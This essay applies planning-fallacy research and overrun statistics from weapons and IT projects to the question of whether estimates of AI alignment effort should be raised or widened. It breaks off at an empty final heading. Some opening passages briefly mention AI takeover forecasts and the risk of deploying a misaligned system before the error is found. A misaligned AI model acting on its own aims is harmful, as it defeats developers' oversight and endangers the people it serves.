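# Whether the history of research overruns should raise estimates of alignment effort or only widen them

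## The planning fallacy and the two conclusions drawn from it

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. Nobody knows how much work this will take. Research and engineering projects tend to take longer and cost more than the people running them expected, partly because of what psychologists call the planning fallacy. Some people conclude from this history that estimates of the work needed for alignment should go up. Others conclude that all such estimates, including long ones, deserve less trust than they get.

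### Why anyone estimates the effort

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" and expects the hard part of alignment to come with later models, whose work people will no longer be able to check by reading it.

Trial and error may not help much at that point. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, point out that in most sciences a mistaken result is eventually found, because someone builds on it or a real system misbehaves. With an AI far more capable than people, an over-optimistic safety assessment could lead developers to deploy a misaligned system before anyone found the mistake, which could be catastrophic. So the work may have to be finished before the system exists. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, applies the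 same logic to each stage of AI development, arguing that safety research takes time and that enough of it has to be done at each stage to make the next one safe.

That gives the research a deadline, though nobody can say when it falls. Irving (2026), until recently chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, expects the next two to ten years to decide the outcome, in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*. In *The Problem* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months.

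People also disagree about how much work remains. Some researchers now think the field is most of the way to solving alignment, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, while others expect the biggest problems still to come. Someone who expects two more years of work and a deadline in five years can carry on as now. If the work will take ten years and the deadline is the same, either AI development has to slow down or the research has to speed up.

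### The planning fallacy

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky coined the term "planning fallacy". In *Intuitive Prediction*, a 1977 report for the US Defense Department that became a journal article in 1979, they observed that scientists and writers underestimate how long a project will take even when they have often missed their own schedules. Wishful thinking explains some of this error but not all of it, since people often make it even when they are penalized for guessing too low.

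This account follows *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) in defining the fallacy as a confident belief that one's own project will go as planned, held despite knowing that the vast majority of similar projects ran late. The paper's example is an academic who carries home a stuffed briefcase on Friday, fully intending to finish everything in it, despite never having got past the first job or two on any earlier weekend. Unlike an ordinary bad guess, the fallacy involves two beliefs, a pessimistic one about such plans in general and an optimistic one about this plan, and the pessimistic one has no effect on the forecast.

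AI research began with an ambitious plan of its own. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) thought that ten people working for two months in 1956 could make a "significant advance" on one or more of a list of problems that included getting machines to use language, form abstractions and improve themselves. They did not promise to solve any of these problems. According to Kube Dojo's *The Summer AI Named Itself*, the only substantial running program on show that summer was one that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon brought with them partway through.

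Kahneman and Tversky traced the fallacy to the kind of information people use. A forecaster who takes the inside view works from the details of the plan, asking what has to be done and what might go wrong. Taking the outside view means setting those details aside and asking how long similar projects usually take. The past projects used for comparison are the reference class.

The inside view tends to produce low estimates because people don't intuitively combine the chances of many separate problems, an error that has little to do with temperament. A building opens on time only if there are no late deliveries, strikes or bad weather. If there are ten such hazards, each independent and with a 10% chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs is about 65%.

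Kahneman's own experience shows both views. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, he describes a team he assembled in the 1970s to write a high-school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year, the members each wrote down how much longer they would need to finish a draft, and their estimates ranged from eighteen months to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also rated the present team slightly below average. Fox had known all this when he wrote down an estimate as optimistic as everyone else's. The team carried on, and the book took eight years.

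Kahneman calls the accuracy of that outside view a fluke, and one expert's memory of a few teams is weak evidence. He argues that the outside view can show roughly where the answer lies if the reference class is good.

That proviso matters a great deal for alignment. A broad class supplies many cases that may have little in common with the project at hand, and narrowing it to improve the fit may leave almost no cases. Kahneman and Tversky accepted that some forecasts, such as the date of an effective cure for leukemia, are "essentially unique" and have hardly any relevant history behind them. They also offered a partial solution. Even when projects in different technologies cannot be compared by cost, they may be comparable by how far each exceeded its budget, because realism in planning is a factor in all of them. This comparison uses the overrun factor, which is the actual time or cost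 divided by the estimate. A project on target has a factor of 1, and the textbook team, which guessed about two years and took eight, had a factor of 4.

### Three meanings of "estimate"

An estimate of the size of the alignment problem may measure total effort (usually in researcher-years or money), the calendar time until the work is done, or the probability of finishing by a given date. McCarthy and colleagues gave both effort and calendar time when they specified ten people for two months, which is twenty person-months of work within one summer.

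A project can overrun on one of these quantities and not on another, or on both by different amounts. In 1957, the planners of the Sydney Opera House expected it to open early in 1963 and cost $7 million. According to Buehler and colleagues, a scaled-down version opened in 1973 and cost $102 million. The project cost nearly 15 times as much as planned and took about 2.7 times as long, sixteen years instead of six.

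The textbook project, by contrast, probably overran more in calendar time than in work. Kahneman remembers illnesses, divorces, trouble with bureaucracies, and long stretches in which the team made little or no progress. The project took eight years, but the hours spent writing probably did not quadruple.

In alignment, effort and calendar time could diverge widely. Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of the alignment research. Under such a plan, the total labour might be many times today's estimates while the completion date hardly changed. Carlsmith thinks automated research would help a lot, but that the amount of time AI systems have to do it still matters.

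The factor of 4 describes a team that finished, so it doesn't account for the chance of giving up. Fox recalled that two in five teams never finished. The outside view therefore gave the textbook team about a 60% chance of finishing within ten years and almost no chance of finishing within six. Buehler and colleagues also note that students who miss their own predictions still usually hand their work in on time, so overrunning an estimate is different from missing a deadline.

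### Raising and widening

A forecast of an uncertain quantity has a middle and a range. For example, a researcher might think that alignment will take a median of ten more calendar years, meaning that a shorter and a longer time are equally likely, and that there is an 80% chance it will take between five and twenty.

Raising this estimate means multiplying it by a typical overrun factor. A factor of 2 moves the median from ten years to twenty and makes the range ten to forty. Widening the estimate leaves the median at ten years but spreads the probability further on both sides, for instance to a range of two and a half to forty years. Both adjustments make forty years more believable, but only widening also makes three years more believable.

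People who favour raising estimates argue that planners' errors lean towards finishing late, even among planners who know about this tendency, so forecasters have to correct for it. If the errors were random, early finishes would be about as common as late ones. Kahneman and Tversky warned that planners who add a margin for slippage rarely add enough, because the new figure stays too close to the old one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, writes in *Planning Fallacy* (2007) that the outside view will give an answer that sounds "hideously long" and ignores everything special about the project, and comments: "This answer is true. Deal with it." By this reasoning, if comparable research typically takes twice as long as its planners expect, a researcher who expects ten years should say twenty.

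People who favour widening take the same history as evidence that forecasters are unreliable. Estimates that alignment will take two years or two hundred, and the claim that it has no solution (in effect an infinite estimate), all come from abstract reasoning about work that nobody has done before. If the history counts against confidence in that sort of reasoning, it counts against all three. This side can also cite Kahneman and Tversky, who reviewed studies in which people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true value. The true value typically fell outside the range more than 25% of the time, instead of the expected 2% or so. People's ranges seemed to miss more often when they knew less about the subject. For the distance between New Delhi and Peking, 28% of the ranges missed, against 15% for London to Tel Aviv, a route of nearly the same length that people knew more about.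 On this view, the researcher should keep ten years as the middle of the forecast and admit that the answer could be three or forty.

A small exercise with alignment researchers can support either conclusion. Raemon (2024), in *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and “Cope”*, asked three junior researchers to plan the whole solution to a level of a puzzle game before making a move. Each judged the level impossible unless some doubtful assumption held, then gave that assumption about a 70% chance of being true. Each tried three times, and all nine plans failed. Someone inclined to raise estimates will point out that every assumption erred in the plan's favor. Someone inclined only to widen them will answer that people reason badly about unfamiliar systems they cannot experiment on, and that confident predictions of failure rely on the same kind of reasoning.

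Kahneman and Tversky themselves recommended moving the estimate and widening the range together. Their rule for the best guess is

corrected estimate = class average + *r* × (intuitive estimate − class average)

where *r* is the correlation between past predictions and outcomes, running from 0 for worthless predictions to 1 for perfect ones. A publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, books of its type sell 4,000 on average, and *r* is 0.6; the corrected estimate is 8,800. The range, meanwhile, should grow toward the range for the whole class. With *r* at 0.4 it should be 92% as wide as the class range, so a forecaster with modest skill has earned only a slightly narrower range than someone who knows nothing about the particular book.

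The publisher's estimate went down because the rule pulls a forecast toward the class average from either side. It raises time estimates only where planners start below that average. Kahneman and Tversky had good reason to think that planners usually do. It is less clear that alignment researchers do, because many of them joined the field out of worry. People who thought the problem was easy would have had less reason to join, and researchers who come to think so may leave. Transformer reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit a job in AI safety believing that current strategies will be enough. The people whose estimates get counted are therefore not a random sample. If this selection effect has already pushed the field's estimates too high, multiplying them by an overrun factor would make them worse.

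People can worry about a problem and still be optimistic about their own plans. The academic with the briefcase was pessimistic about weekends in general but not about the coming one. An alignment researcher could likewise expect the field to fail and still expect a favourite project to work by spring. Estimates may also depend on whose work is being judged. When Buehler and colleagues asked participants to forecast another person's task, they overestimated how long it would take. Many of the most pessimistic estimates in alignment come from people judging other people's plans.

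## What raising and widening each do to the chance of meeting a deadline

If developers need to solve alignment by a certain date, raising an estimate always makes success by that date look less likely. Widening the estimate makes success look less likely if the estimate falls before the date, and more likely if it falls after. A simple model of project time shows how large each effect is.

### The lognormal model

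Projects can run late by much more than they can finish early, because no job takes less than zero time and there is hardly any limit on how long one can take. *Time Predictions* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2018), a book on how people forecast their own work, cites a remarkably successful infrastructure project in Denver that finished 22 months ahead of schedule. Even that project took most of its schedule of about seven years. The Sagrada Família church in Barcelona, begun in 1883, was only 15% complete in 1926. A late project is also exposed for longer to bad luck that can delay it further. The Sagrada Família was still under construction when the Spanish Civil War broke out.

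A lognormal distribution has this lopsided shape. It describes a quantity whose logarithm follows a bell curve, so errors multiply the time needed, and the work is as likely to take less than half the median time as more than double it. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen think the lognormal suits most kinds of time use.

The distribution has two parameters, the median, *m*, and the log-spread, *s*, which is the standard deviation of the bell curve. The true time has about a two-thirds chance of lying within a factor of *e*^*s* of the median, which is a factor of 1.6 when *s* is 0.5 and 4.5 when *s* is 1.5. A median forecast of ten years with an 80% range of five to twenty has an *s* of about 0.54, and stretching the range to between two and a half and forty years doubles *s*.

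The chance of finishing by a deadline *D* is then

chance = Φ( ln(*D*/*m*) / *s* )

The natural logarithm of the ratio *D*/*m*, written ln(*D*/*m*), is zero if the deadline equals the median, positive if the deadline is later and negative if it is earlier. Dividing it by *s* expresses the gap between deadline and median in units of the forecaster's uncertainty. Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point, which is 50% at zero, 84% at one unit above zero and 16% at one unit below.

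### A ten-year deadline

Suppose the deadline is ten years away. An optimist's median estimate for alignment is five more calendar years, with *s* at 0.5. The deadline is twice the median, and the natural logarithm of 2 is 0.69, so on a log scale the deadline is 0.69 / 0.5 = 1.39 standard deviations above the median. About 92% of a bell curve lies below that point, so the optimist should put the chance of meeting the deadline at about 92%. A pessimist with the same *s* and a median of forty years should put it at 0.3%.

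| Forecast | Median (years) | *s* | Mean (years) | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 5 | 0.5 | 5.7 | 92% |
| Optimist, raised by 1.5 | 7.5 | 0.5 | 8.5 | 72% |
| Optimist, raised by 2.5 | 12.5 | 0.5 | 14.2 | 33% |
| Optimist, widened | 5 | 1.5 | 15.4 | 68% |
| Pessimist | 40 | 0.5 | 45 | 0.3% |
| Pessimist, raised by 2.5 | 100 | 0.5 | 113 | 0.0002% |
| Pessimist, widened | 40 | 1.5 | 123 | 18% |

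For the optimist, widening to 1.5 lowers the chance of meeting the deadline about as much as raising the estimate by a factor of 1.6. For the pessimist, widening increases the chance and raising reduces it, but widening has a much larger effect. Widening the pessimist's forecast and raising it by a factor of 2.5 would give a 6% chance, some twenty times the original. Canceling the effect of widening would take an overrun factor of 16. A person who follows Kahneman and Tversky's advice to correct both the middle and the range could therefore end up more hopeful about a pessimistic estimate than before.

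Whether someone is an optimist in this sense depends on the deadline. If the deadline were two years away, the five-year forecast would fall after it, and widening the forecast would raise the chance of meeting the deadline from 3% to 27%.

### The pull toward 50%

Widening a forecast shrinks the distance between its median and the deadline in units of *s*, but the median stays on the same side of the deadline. The chance of meeting the deadline therefore moves toward 50% without crossing it. If the median falls exactly on the deadline, the chance stays at 50%.

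The optimist loses 24 percentage points and the pessimist gains only 17, because the optimist's median is a factor of 2 from the deadline and the pessimist's is a factor of 4. A milder pessimist with a median of twenty years, also a factor of 2 from the deadline, would gain 24 points, going from 8% to 32%.

A forecast can be much less certain than *s* = 1.5. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) considers problems such as fusion power, where people can't guess even the order of magnitude of the resources required. The essay's rough test is that no tenfold range of difficulty should hold more than 30% of the probability. A lognormal forecast passes that test only if *s* is about 3 or more. At *s* = 3, the optimist's chance of meeting the deadline is 59% and the pessimist's is 32%, so their large disagreement about the median leads to only a fairly small disagreement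 about the deadline.

That doesn't make 50% the natural answer for someone who knows nothing, because the answer depends on the shortest and longest times they consider possible, which are guesses. Cotton-Barratt also suggests treating the difficulty of such problems as roughly flat on a logarithmic scale, which makes each doubling of effort equally likely to bring success. Applied to calendar time, someone who knew only that alignment would take between one year and a thousand would put a 33% chance on finishing within ten years, and each doubling of the time would add 10 percentage points. If the upper limit were a hundred years, the chance of finishing within ten would be 50%.

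Yudkowsky (2021) argues in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that uncertainty by itself should not push an estimate later. He discusses when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability, will arrive, but the reasoning applies to any forecast of time. An invented character, Humbali, argues that anyone who might be wrong should move toward a later, more spread-out forecast because it has more entropy, a measure of how thinly a forecast spreads its probability. Yudkowsky replies that a forecast with a median of 50,000 years would have even more entropy, yet it would imply about 99% confidence that AGI won't arrive in the next thousand years, which even Humbali finds overconfident.

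In the lognormal model, Humbali's mistake is to raise the estimate as a way of expressing humility. Measured in years, the entropy of a lognormal forecast is ln *m* + ln *s* plus a constant, where *m* is the median and *s* is the spread, so doubling either adds the same amount. On a logarithmic scale, entropy depends only on *s*, and more uncertainty leaves the median unchanged. Yudkowsky does move his own dates slightly later, but he does so because events seem to arrive later than he guesses. He is correcting for a bias, which, unlike uncertainty alone, justifies raising an estimate.

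Widening also can't correct a median that is badly off. The forecast Yudkowsky attacked, a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, put the median for AGI at 2050, with very wide intervals on both sides. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a date in the 2050s no longer looks plausible, and most current estimates run from the late 2020s to the 2040s. The report's intervals included those earlier dates, but anyone who used it to judge whether AGI was more likely than not by 2045 would have concluded that it was not, however wide the intervals were.

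### Mean, median and deadline

Widening leaves the median where it was, but it raises the mean. A one-week task that is equally likely to take half a week, one week or two has a median of one week and a mean of 1.17, in an example from Bernhardsson (2019), in *Why software projects take longer than you think*. The week lost in the bad case outweighs the half-week saved in the good one. In a lognormal distribution the mean is

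mean = *m* × exp(*s*²/2)

When *s* increases from 0.5 to 1.5, the multiplier goes from 1.13 to 3.08 and the optimist's mean from 5.7 years to 15.4, while the median stays at five. So a record of large average overruns does not by itself show that planners are biased. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen cite a study of 4,000 software projects in which the median overrun was about zero and the mean was 107%.

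Forecasts with similar means can also give very different chances of meeting a deadline. Raising the optimist's estimate by 2.5 gives a mean of 14.2 years and a 33% chance of finishing within ten years, while widening it gives a mean of 15.4 years and a 68% chance. The widened forecast has a high mean because of a minority of very long outcomes, but an outcome that misses the deadline by sixty years lowers the chance of meeting it no more than one that misses by a year.

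Which figure to use depends on the decision. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen illustrate this with a commute that most often takes about 30 minutes, has a median of 37 and a mean of 40, and takes less than 55 minutes on nine days out of ten. Someone estimating total driving time for a year should use the mean. The median suits someone who wants a single estimate with the smallest average error, and a driver who needs to be on time should allow 55 minutes.

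A funder who expects to pay an alignment team every year until it finishes needs to know the mean time to completion, which determines what the commitment will cost on average. A government deciding whether to let AI development continue toward a fixed date needs to know the chance that the alignment work will be finished by then. If the government can move the date, it has to decide how sure it wants to be of meeting it. Some project managers set budgets at the level they expect to be sufficient 85% of the time. By that standard, the government would allow 8.4 years under the optimist's original forecast, 21 if the forecast is raised by a factor of 2.5, and 24 if it is widened. A cautious planner should therefore respond to widening with a longer delay, even though the median hasn't moved.

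### Estimates made of parts

Widening preserves the median only if you widen the estimate for the whole project rather than for each task. In Bernhardsson's calculations, three tasks that each have a median of one week and an *s* of 1 take a median of about four weeks in total, because medians don't add up as means do. The mean total is five weeks. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe an IT project with 443 recorded tasks, of which 215 took less time than predicted and 196 took more. The project still overran by 15%, because the overruns added up to more time than the savings.

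An optimist might have reached five years by adding up stages of research that must be done in sequence. Widening the forecast for every stage would then raise the total, so people who mean only to admit uncertainty about each stage are also predicting that the project will take longer.

The effect of widening also depends on whether alignment needs several efforts to succeed or only one of them. Suppose it requires solving three independent problems, people work on all three at once, and the optimist's forecast applies to each. The chance of solving them all within ten years is 77%, and widening cuts it to 31%, well below 50%. Now suppose any one of three independent approaches would be enough, and the pessimist's forecast applies to each. The chance that at least one succeeds in time is under 1%, and widening increases it to 44%.

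Real research problems are seldom independent. A discovery that rules out one approach may rule out the others too, and this dependence would shrink both effects. Still, people who argue for widening should say whether they think alignment needs every part of a plan to work or only one of several plans.

### When the deadline is uncertain too

The ten-year deadline is itself uncertain. Ord (2026) argues in *Broad Timelines* that disagreement among experts should leave everyone with a wide forecast of when AI will transform the world. Ord's own median is 2038, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. Ord chose to forecast this threshold partly because it indicates when people need to have solved alignment.

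An interval that wide corresponds to a log-spread of about 1.4. If the deadline is also lognormal, and independent of the time the research takes, the same formula works with *D* as the median deadline and the square root of *s*² + *s*<sub>D</sub>² in place of *s*, where *s*<sub>D</sub> is the deadline's log-spread. With the median deadline still at ten years, the optimist's chance of finishing in time falls from 92% to 68%, and the pessimist's rises from 0.3% to 17%. Widening the effort estimate instead gave almost the same figures.

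Once the deadline is this uncertain, further adjustments to the estimate matter less. Widening the estimate's spread to 1.5 lowers the optimist's chance of meeting the deadline from 68% to 63% and raises the pessimist's from 17% to 25%. Raising the optimist's estimate by a factor of 2.5 lowers the chance to 44%, compared with 33% under a fixed deadline. Raising retains more of its effect than widening does because it shifts the median, and uncertainty about the deadline reduces the effect of that shift without removing it.

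The assumption of independence is doubtful, because more capable AI would bring the deadline closer and might also speed up the research. If the two dates move together, the gap between them is less uncertain than in this calculation.

### Learning from delay

Spread also determines how much people should change their minds when work runs late. Suppose five years pass without a solution. The optimist with *s* at 0.5 should still see an 83% chance of success in the remaining five years. With *s* at 1.5 the chance is 36%, because a wide forecast includes many outcomes far longer than ten years and the delay has made all of them more likely. *σ-driven project management* (Bernhardsson, 2022) applies the lognormal model to the question of when to give up on a project. The answer depends on spread for the same reason, so two teams with the same median can reasonably respond to the same delay in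 opposite ways.

### The chance that no solution comes

Everything so far assumes that the work will eventually succeed. To drop that assumption, let *q* be the probability that nobody ever reaches a solution, either because none exists or because people can't find it. The chance of meeting the deadline becomes

chance = (1 − *q*) × Φ( ln(*D*/*m*) / *s* )

where *m* and *s* now describe the time needed if a solution does come. With *q* at 20%, the optimist's chance falls from 92% to 73%, and no extension of the deadline can take it above 80%. The mean time becomes infinite for any *q* above zero, which makes it useless as a guide to planning.

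A positive *q* also means that widening moves every forecast toward half of 1 − *q*, here 40%, instead of toward 50%. The optimist's 73% becomes 54% when *s* is 1.5 and 47% when *s* is 3, so widening can now move a forecast from above 50% to below it.

Multiplying an estimate by an overrun factor doesn't change *q*, the probability that the problem can't be solved, because *q* is not a length of time. Widening the estimate by increasing *s* doesn't change it either. In a reply to a reader, Cotton-Barratt recommends separately estimating the probability that a problem is solvable and scaling the value of working on it by that probability. *q* should rise as time passes without success. If it starts at 20%, it should reach 33% once the median time to a solution, assuming one exists, has passed.

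Medical statisticians have used the same mixture for decades, but in their case "never" is the good outcome. *Disease-specific survival for limited-stage small-cell lung cancer affected by statistical method* (Tai, Chapman and colleagues, 2007) describes a model in which some patients are cured and never die of the disease, while the survival times of the rest are lognormal. The model suits this cancer because very few patients die of it more than five years after treatment, so doctors can eventually tell who was cured.

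Without that knowledge, a group that never has the event is hard to tell apart from a group that has it late. Putter and Andersen (2026), in *No cure for cure models*, simulated 5,000 patients, all of whom would eventually relapse. Relapses happened to become rare just as the observation period ended, and standard methods estimated that 54 to 56% of patients were cured. With a longer observation period the estimate fell to about 25%, though the true share was zero. Alignment researchers have the same difficulty, because years without a solution would look much the same whether the problem was impossible or just took a very long time to solve.

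Even in ordinary software work, the line between a very late task and an impossible one is blurred. Bernhardsson fitted a model to a set of real projects, letting the spread of overruns vary from task to task. In the fitted model, one task in a hundred overruns by a factor of at least 32, and one in ten thousand by a factor of 55 million. Bernhardsson reads the extreme cases as tasks that are essentially impossible. The fit rests on a single dataset, and its far tail is extrapolation. But if the deadline for alignment is ten years away, a solution that would take a million years misses it just as surely as having no solution at all.

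Someone who is 99% sure that alignment has no solution must put the chance of meeting the deadline below 1% for any values of *m* and *s*, including the optimist's. Raising it above 1% would take evidence about *q*, such as how often problems that experts declared impossible turned out to be solvable.

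## How much of the overrun record is bias and how much is spread

Marshall and Meckling (1962), in *Predictability of the Costs, Time, and Success of Development*, measured both the bias and the spread of errors in estimates for American weapons. They found that early estimates were much too low on the whole, and that multiplying every estimate by a standard factor to remove that bias would still have left a sizable error.

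### Twenty-two weapon systems

Marshall and Meckling took the earliest and latest available estimates of unit production cost for each of 22 systems, which their colleague Eugene Brussell had collected, and divided the latest by the earliest. The ratio is close to an overrun factor, though for some systems the latest figure was still a forecast. It averaged 6.5, or 4.1 without one missile whose ratio was 57.6.

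These raw ratios overstate the error. Prices had risen by an average of 28% between the two estimates, and the military usually bought fewer units than planned, often because each unit had become so expensive. Short production runs cost more per unit, so an estimate for a long run looks further off than it was. Brussell and another RAND researcher, Robert Summers, each used their own judgment to correct the same data for both effects. Marshall and Meckling printed both sets of results, labeled A and B.

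| Type of system | Number | Mean factor, unadjusted | Mean factor, set A | Mean factor, set B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 9 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Bombers | 3 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| Cargo planes and tankers | 4 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Missiles | 6 | 17.1 | 6.4 | 4.1 |
| All | 22 | 6.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |

In their text, Marshall and Meckling describe the adjusted results as increases of 240 to 300%, which confuses a factor with an increase. A factor of 2.4 is an increase of 140%, and a factor of 3.2 is an increase of 220%.

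The two sets differ most for the missile with the largest raw ratio, whose factor is 14.7 in set A and 6.4 in set B. Some of the spread in the record therefore comes from the difficulty of measuring overruns, not from the planners.

For ten of the systems, Marshall and Meckling could also compare the predicted time to first operational use with the actual time. All ten were four months to five years late. The overrun factors ranged from 1.1 to 2.5, with a mean of 1.5.

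Predictions of performance were more accurate than predictions of cost and schedule. Contractors faced heavier penalties for missing a technical requirement than for missing a budget or a date, so when a design ran into trouble they usually spent more money or took more time. The overrun factors therefore describe projects that mostly kept to their technical goals, which makes them more relevant to alignment than figures from projects that stayed on budget by delivering less.

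### Separating bias from spread

Because spread alone raises the mean of a lognormal distribution, an average overrun factor mixes bias with spread. Logarithms separate the two.

To separate bias from spread in the ten schedule factors, we take their natural logarithms, which are 0.92, 0.69, 0.47, 0.41, 0.41, 0.41, 0.26, 0.18, 0.18 and 0.10. These add up to about 4.02 and average 0.40. The geometric mean of the factors is therefore *e*^0.40, or 1.49, which measures the bias. The spread is the standard deviation of the logarithms, which is the log-spread *s* of the lognormal model. Their squared differences from the average add up to 0.56, and dividing by nine and taking the square root gives an *s* of 0.25.

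The same steps give a geometric mean of 1.84 and a log-spread of 0.73 for the cost factors in set B. For set A, the values are 2.15 and 0.82. A lognormal distribution with set B's values would have a mean of 2.4, the same as the mean in the table. Bias alone would have produced an average factor of 1.84, and spread multiplied that by 1.3.

A planner who trusted this record would both raise and widen early estimates. They would multiply a cost estimate by 1.84 and give an 80% range of 0.7 to 4.7 times the original figure. For time, the multiplier would be 1.49 and the range only 1.1 to 2.1, so the planner would have good reason to expect a delay and a fairly good idea of its length.

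The relative size of the two errors can be expressed as

bias share = *b*² / (*b*² + *s*²)

where *b* is the average logarithm. The share is the proportion of the squared error, on a log scale, that disappears when every estimate is multiplied by the same factor. It is 41% for cost in set B and 72% for time.

Marshall and Meckling thought large errors were inevitable in a decade of technological upheaval, but they were puzzled that so much of the error was bias, since upheaval should produce pleasant surprises as well as unpleasant ones. In set B, 16 systems cost more than their first estimates, five cost less and one cost the same. They attributed the bias partly to contractors' incentive to bid low.

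With so few systems, the direction of the bias is much more certain than its size. A conventional 95% confidence interval is 1.3 to 2.5 for the typical cost factor and about 1.25 to 1.8 for the typical schedule factor.

### Ambition and error

Marshall and Meckling also asked technical experts how large an advance each system required. The set B factors give these results when converted to logarithms:

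| Technical advance | Number of systems | Geometric mean | Log-spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 6 | 1.3 | 0.36 |
| Medium | 6 | 1.5 | 0.59 |
| Large | 10 | 2.5 | 0.89 |

Bias and spread are both larger for more ambitious projects. A new cargo plane typically used engines that had flown for years in other aircraft, and sometimes an airframe only slightly different from an existing one. The missiles needed computers that could guide them without a pilot, and many needed types of propulsion that engineers had little experience with.

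For three of the ten systems with large advances, the earliest estimate that Brussell could find dated from fairly late in development, and their factors were 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8. Without them, the geometric mean rises to 3.7 and the log-spread falls to 0.75, so the bias share rises from about half to three quarters. The other seven, which combined a large advance with an early estimate, are the best evidence in the weapons data for raising estimates, but seven is a small sample, and one of them came in under its estimate.

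Knowing how ambitious a project is doesn't help a planner much in predicting its overrun, because the three categories account for only about a sixth of the variation in the logarithms of the overruns. The experts also gave their ratings after most of the overruns had happened, and hindsight may have made some projects look more ambitious than they had seemed at the start.

A later RAND study found the same link between ambition and overruns. Harman and Henrichsen (1970), in *A Methodology for Cost Factor Comparison and Prediction*, compared 15 weapons of the 1960s with Brussell's data from the 1950s. They modeled the logarithm of the cost factor using the time left until delivery and a rating of the technical advance. In two of their three models, a typical program's cost factor fell from about 1.4 in the 1950s to between 1.2 and 1.3 in the 1960s, and in the third it hardly changed. They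 attributed the improvement to shorter and less ambitious programs. They found no significant change in the accuracy of estimates for programs of the same length and difficulty.

The study's preferred additive model left a log-spread of 0.47 unexplained for aircraft and missiles of the 1950s, but only 0.15 for those of the 1960s. The second figure is probably too low, because the costs recorded as actual were still projections for six of the 15 newer weapons, including the two most expensive. The ratings of technical advance also came from a small survey within RAND.

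To show how a planner could use their model, Harman and Henrichsen applied it to a fighter expected to cost $1 billion, take 42 months and require a fairly large advance. The model raised the cost forecast to $1.29 billion, with a one-standard-error range of $1.13 billion to $1.48 billion. Another version, fitted to the same aircraft, put the cost at $1.52 billion. The choice of model could therefore matter more than the uncertainty in either forecast.

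### Thousands of IT projects

Marshall and Meckling warned that their results might not apply outside the military. The largest dataset on information technology (IT) projects looks very different. In *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022) compared estimated and actual costs for 4,677 projects that finished between 2002 and 2014. About half the projects came from private companies and consultancies, and the rest from US government agencies. They took each estimate from the final business case, the document an organization uses to decide whether to go ahead.

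The median IT project cost almost exactly what its planners expected, with a ratio of 1.0, and underruns were about as common as overruns. A minority of disastrous overruns raised the mean ratio to 1.8, so multiplying every estimate by 1.8 would have set most budgets far too high. The geometric mean for the weapons was nearly the same, but there it described the typical project, which cost about 1.8 times its estimate.

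These disasters follow a power law, a distribution in which very large values become rarer at a steady and fairly slow rate. Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted one to the 495 projects that cost more than twice their estimates, and found an exponent of 2.3. Among those projects, the share whose cost ratio exceeded *x* is roughly

share above *x* = (*x* / 2)^(−1.3)

The exponent in this formula is smaller by one because the formula counts all projects beyond *x*, while the original exponent describes how many lie near *x*. By this formula, about 12% of projects that cost at least twice their budgets ended up costing at least ten times their budgets.

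The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is undefined when the exponent is 2.3. Each time the cost ratio doubles, the squared distance roughly quadruples, but projects of that size become only about 2.5 times rarer. Each doubling therefore adds more to the variance than the one before, and the total grows without limit. The mean is finite because each doubling only doubles a project's contribution to it, which the drop in frequency outweighs.

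Any finite sample still has a variance, but it depends heavily on the few worst projects. The largest overrun was on a small workflow job that was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000. That job and the next worst project account for about 40% of the sample's variance. A planner who used the sample's standard deviation to decide how far to widen an estimate would be relying heavily on two projects out of 4,677.

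Flyvbjerg and colleagues go further and say that the average IT overrun doesn't exist. They base this on fits to the tail that start at ratios between about 7 and 19, where the exponent falls below 2. This is weak evidence, because whether a mean exists depends on the far end of the tail, and their fitted exponent rises again when they start from higher ratios, where few projects are left.

Schedule overruns were less extreme than cost overruns. The exponent was 3.3 for the 962 projects with schedule data, high enough for the variance to be finite, and 2.6 for the 158 projects with data on staff effort. If these fits hold, about 8% of projects that took at least twice their planned effort took at least ten times the plan, compared with 2.5% of those that took at least twice their planned time. A forecast of total researcher-years for alignment may therefore need a much longer upper tail than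 a forecast of the completion date.

To explain the tail, Flyvbjerg and colleagues simulated a project with 300 components. About half had no links to the others, and one had links to 75. In each run a random component overran, and the overrun spread to every component linked to it, then to the components linked to those. Over 5,000 runs, the total costs had a tail with an exponent of 2.5, close to that of the real projects. Every simulated project overran, so the simulation can show how a small problem becomes a huge one, but not why the typical real project finished on budget.

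The IT data support widening estimates and give little reason to raise them, with most of the extra range on the expensive side. But the data may make planners look more accurate than they were. Only 29 of the 367 firms approached agreed to take part, and firms that keep good records may also run projects well. The sample leaves out terminated projects. The data also cover cost but not whether the finished system did what its users needed, so a project that stayed on budget by dropping features counts as a success.

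### The newest figures

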